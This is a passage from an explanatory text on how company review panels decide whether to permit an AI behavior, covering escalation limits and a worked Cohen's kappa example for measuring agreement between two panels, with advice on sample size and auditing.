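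Three reviewers who always vote together could escalate every decision they lose, so the company might allow only one escalation per case unless new evidence appears. A more serious objection is that directors may care more about revenue than the reviewers do. If the higher committee cannot stop the role play, or never would, escalation does little more than let the three reviewers state their case.

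### Checking whether two panels agree

The next panel of nine might decide the same case differently. To find out how often this happens, a company can give two panels the same 20 past cases and compare their decisions. If each panel permits the behavior in 12 cases and they agree on 16, they have decided four of the 20 differently.

| | Panel B permits | Panel B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
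| **Panel A permits** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Panel A refuses** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The raw agreement is 16 out of 20 cases, or 80 percent, but some of that would happen by chance. Each panel permits 60 percent of cases, so two panels that decided at random at that rate would both permit 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6) and both refuse 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), agreeing 52 percent of the time.

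Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It divides the improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These panels scored a little over halfway between the two.

Raw agreement can be very misleading when panels permit almost everything. If each panel permitted 18 of the 20 cases and they again agreed on 16, they would never have refused the same case. Raw agreement would still be 80 percent, but chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa about −0.11. An auditor should therefore include plenty of cases that the panels are likely to refuse.

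Twenty cases are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. With these results, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. A hundred cases with the same proportions would narrow it to about 0.42 to 0.75. But if each of 18 reviewers spends half an hour on a case, 20 cases take 180 hours of staff time, and a hundred would take 900.

A company should not expect its reviewers to agree as closely as researchers do when they sort text into categories. Two members of the Stanford team independently labeled which risks a set of statements and comments mentioned, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.96. Agreeing on which risks a text mentions is easier than agreeing on whether a risk is acceptable.

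The four cases on which the panels disagreed deserve more attention than the score. In this example, each panel permitted two cases that the other refused, so neither was stricter overall. If Panel A had permitted all four and Panel B none, the company might suspect that one panel was applying a lower standard. If the panels still disagree after the auditor corrects errors of fact and wording, the company has to choose a rule or accept that the answer will depend on which panel reviews the case.

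The auditor should also resubmit a few of the cases to each panel some months later, mixed in with its ordinary work. If Panel A contradicts its own earlier decisions as often as it contradicts Panel B's, replacing its members or merging the panels is unlikely to help much. High agreement needs checking too, because two panels with the same training and managers can make the same mistake in all 20 cases and still score a perfect 1.
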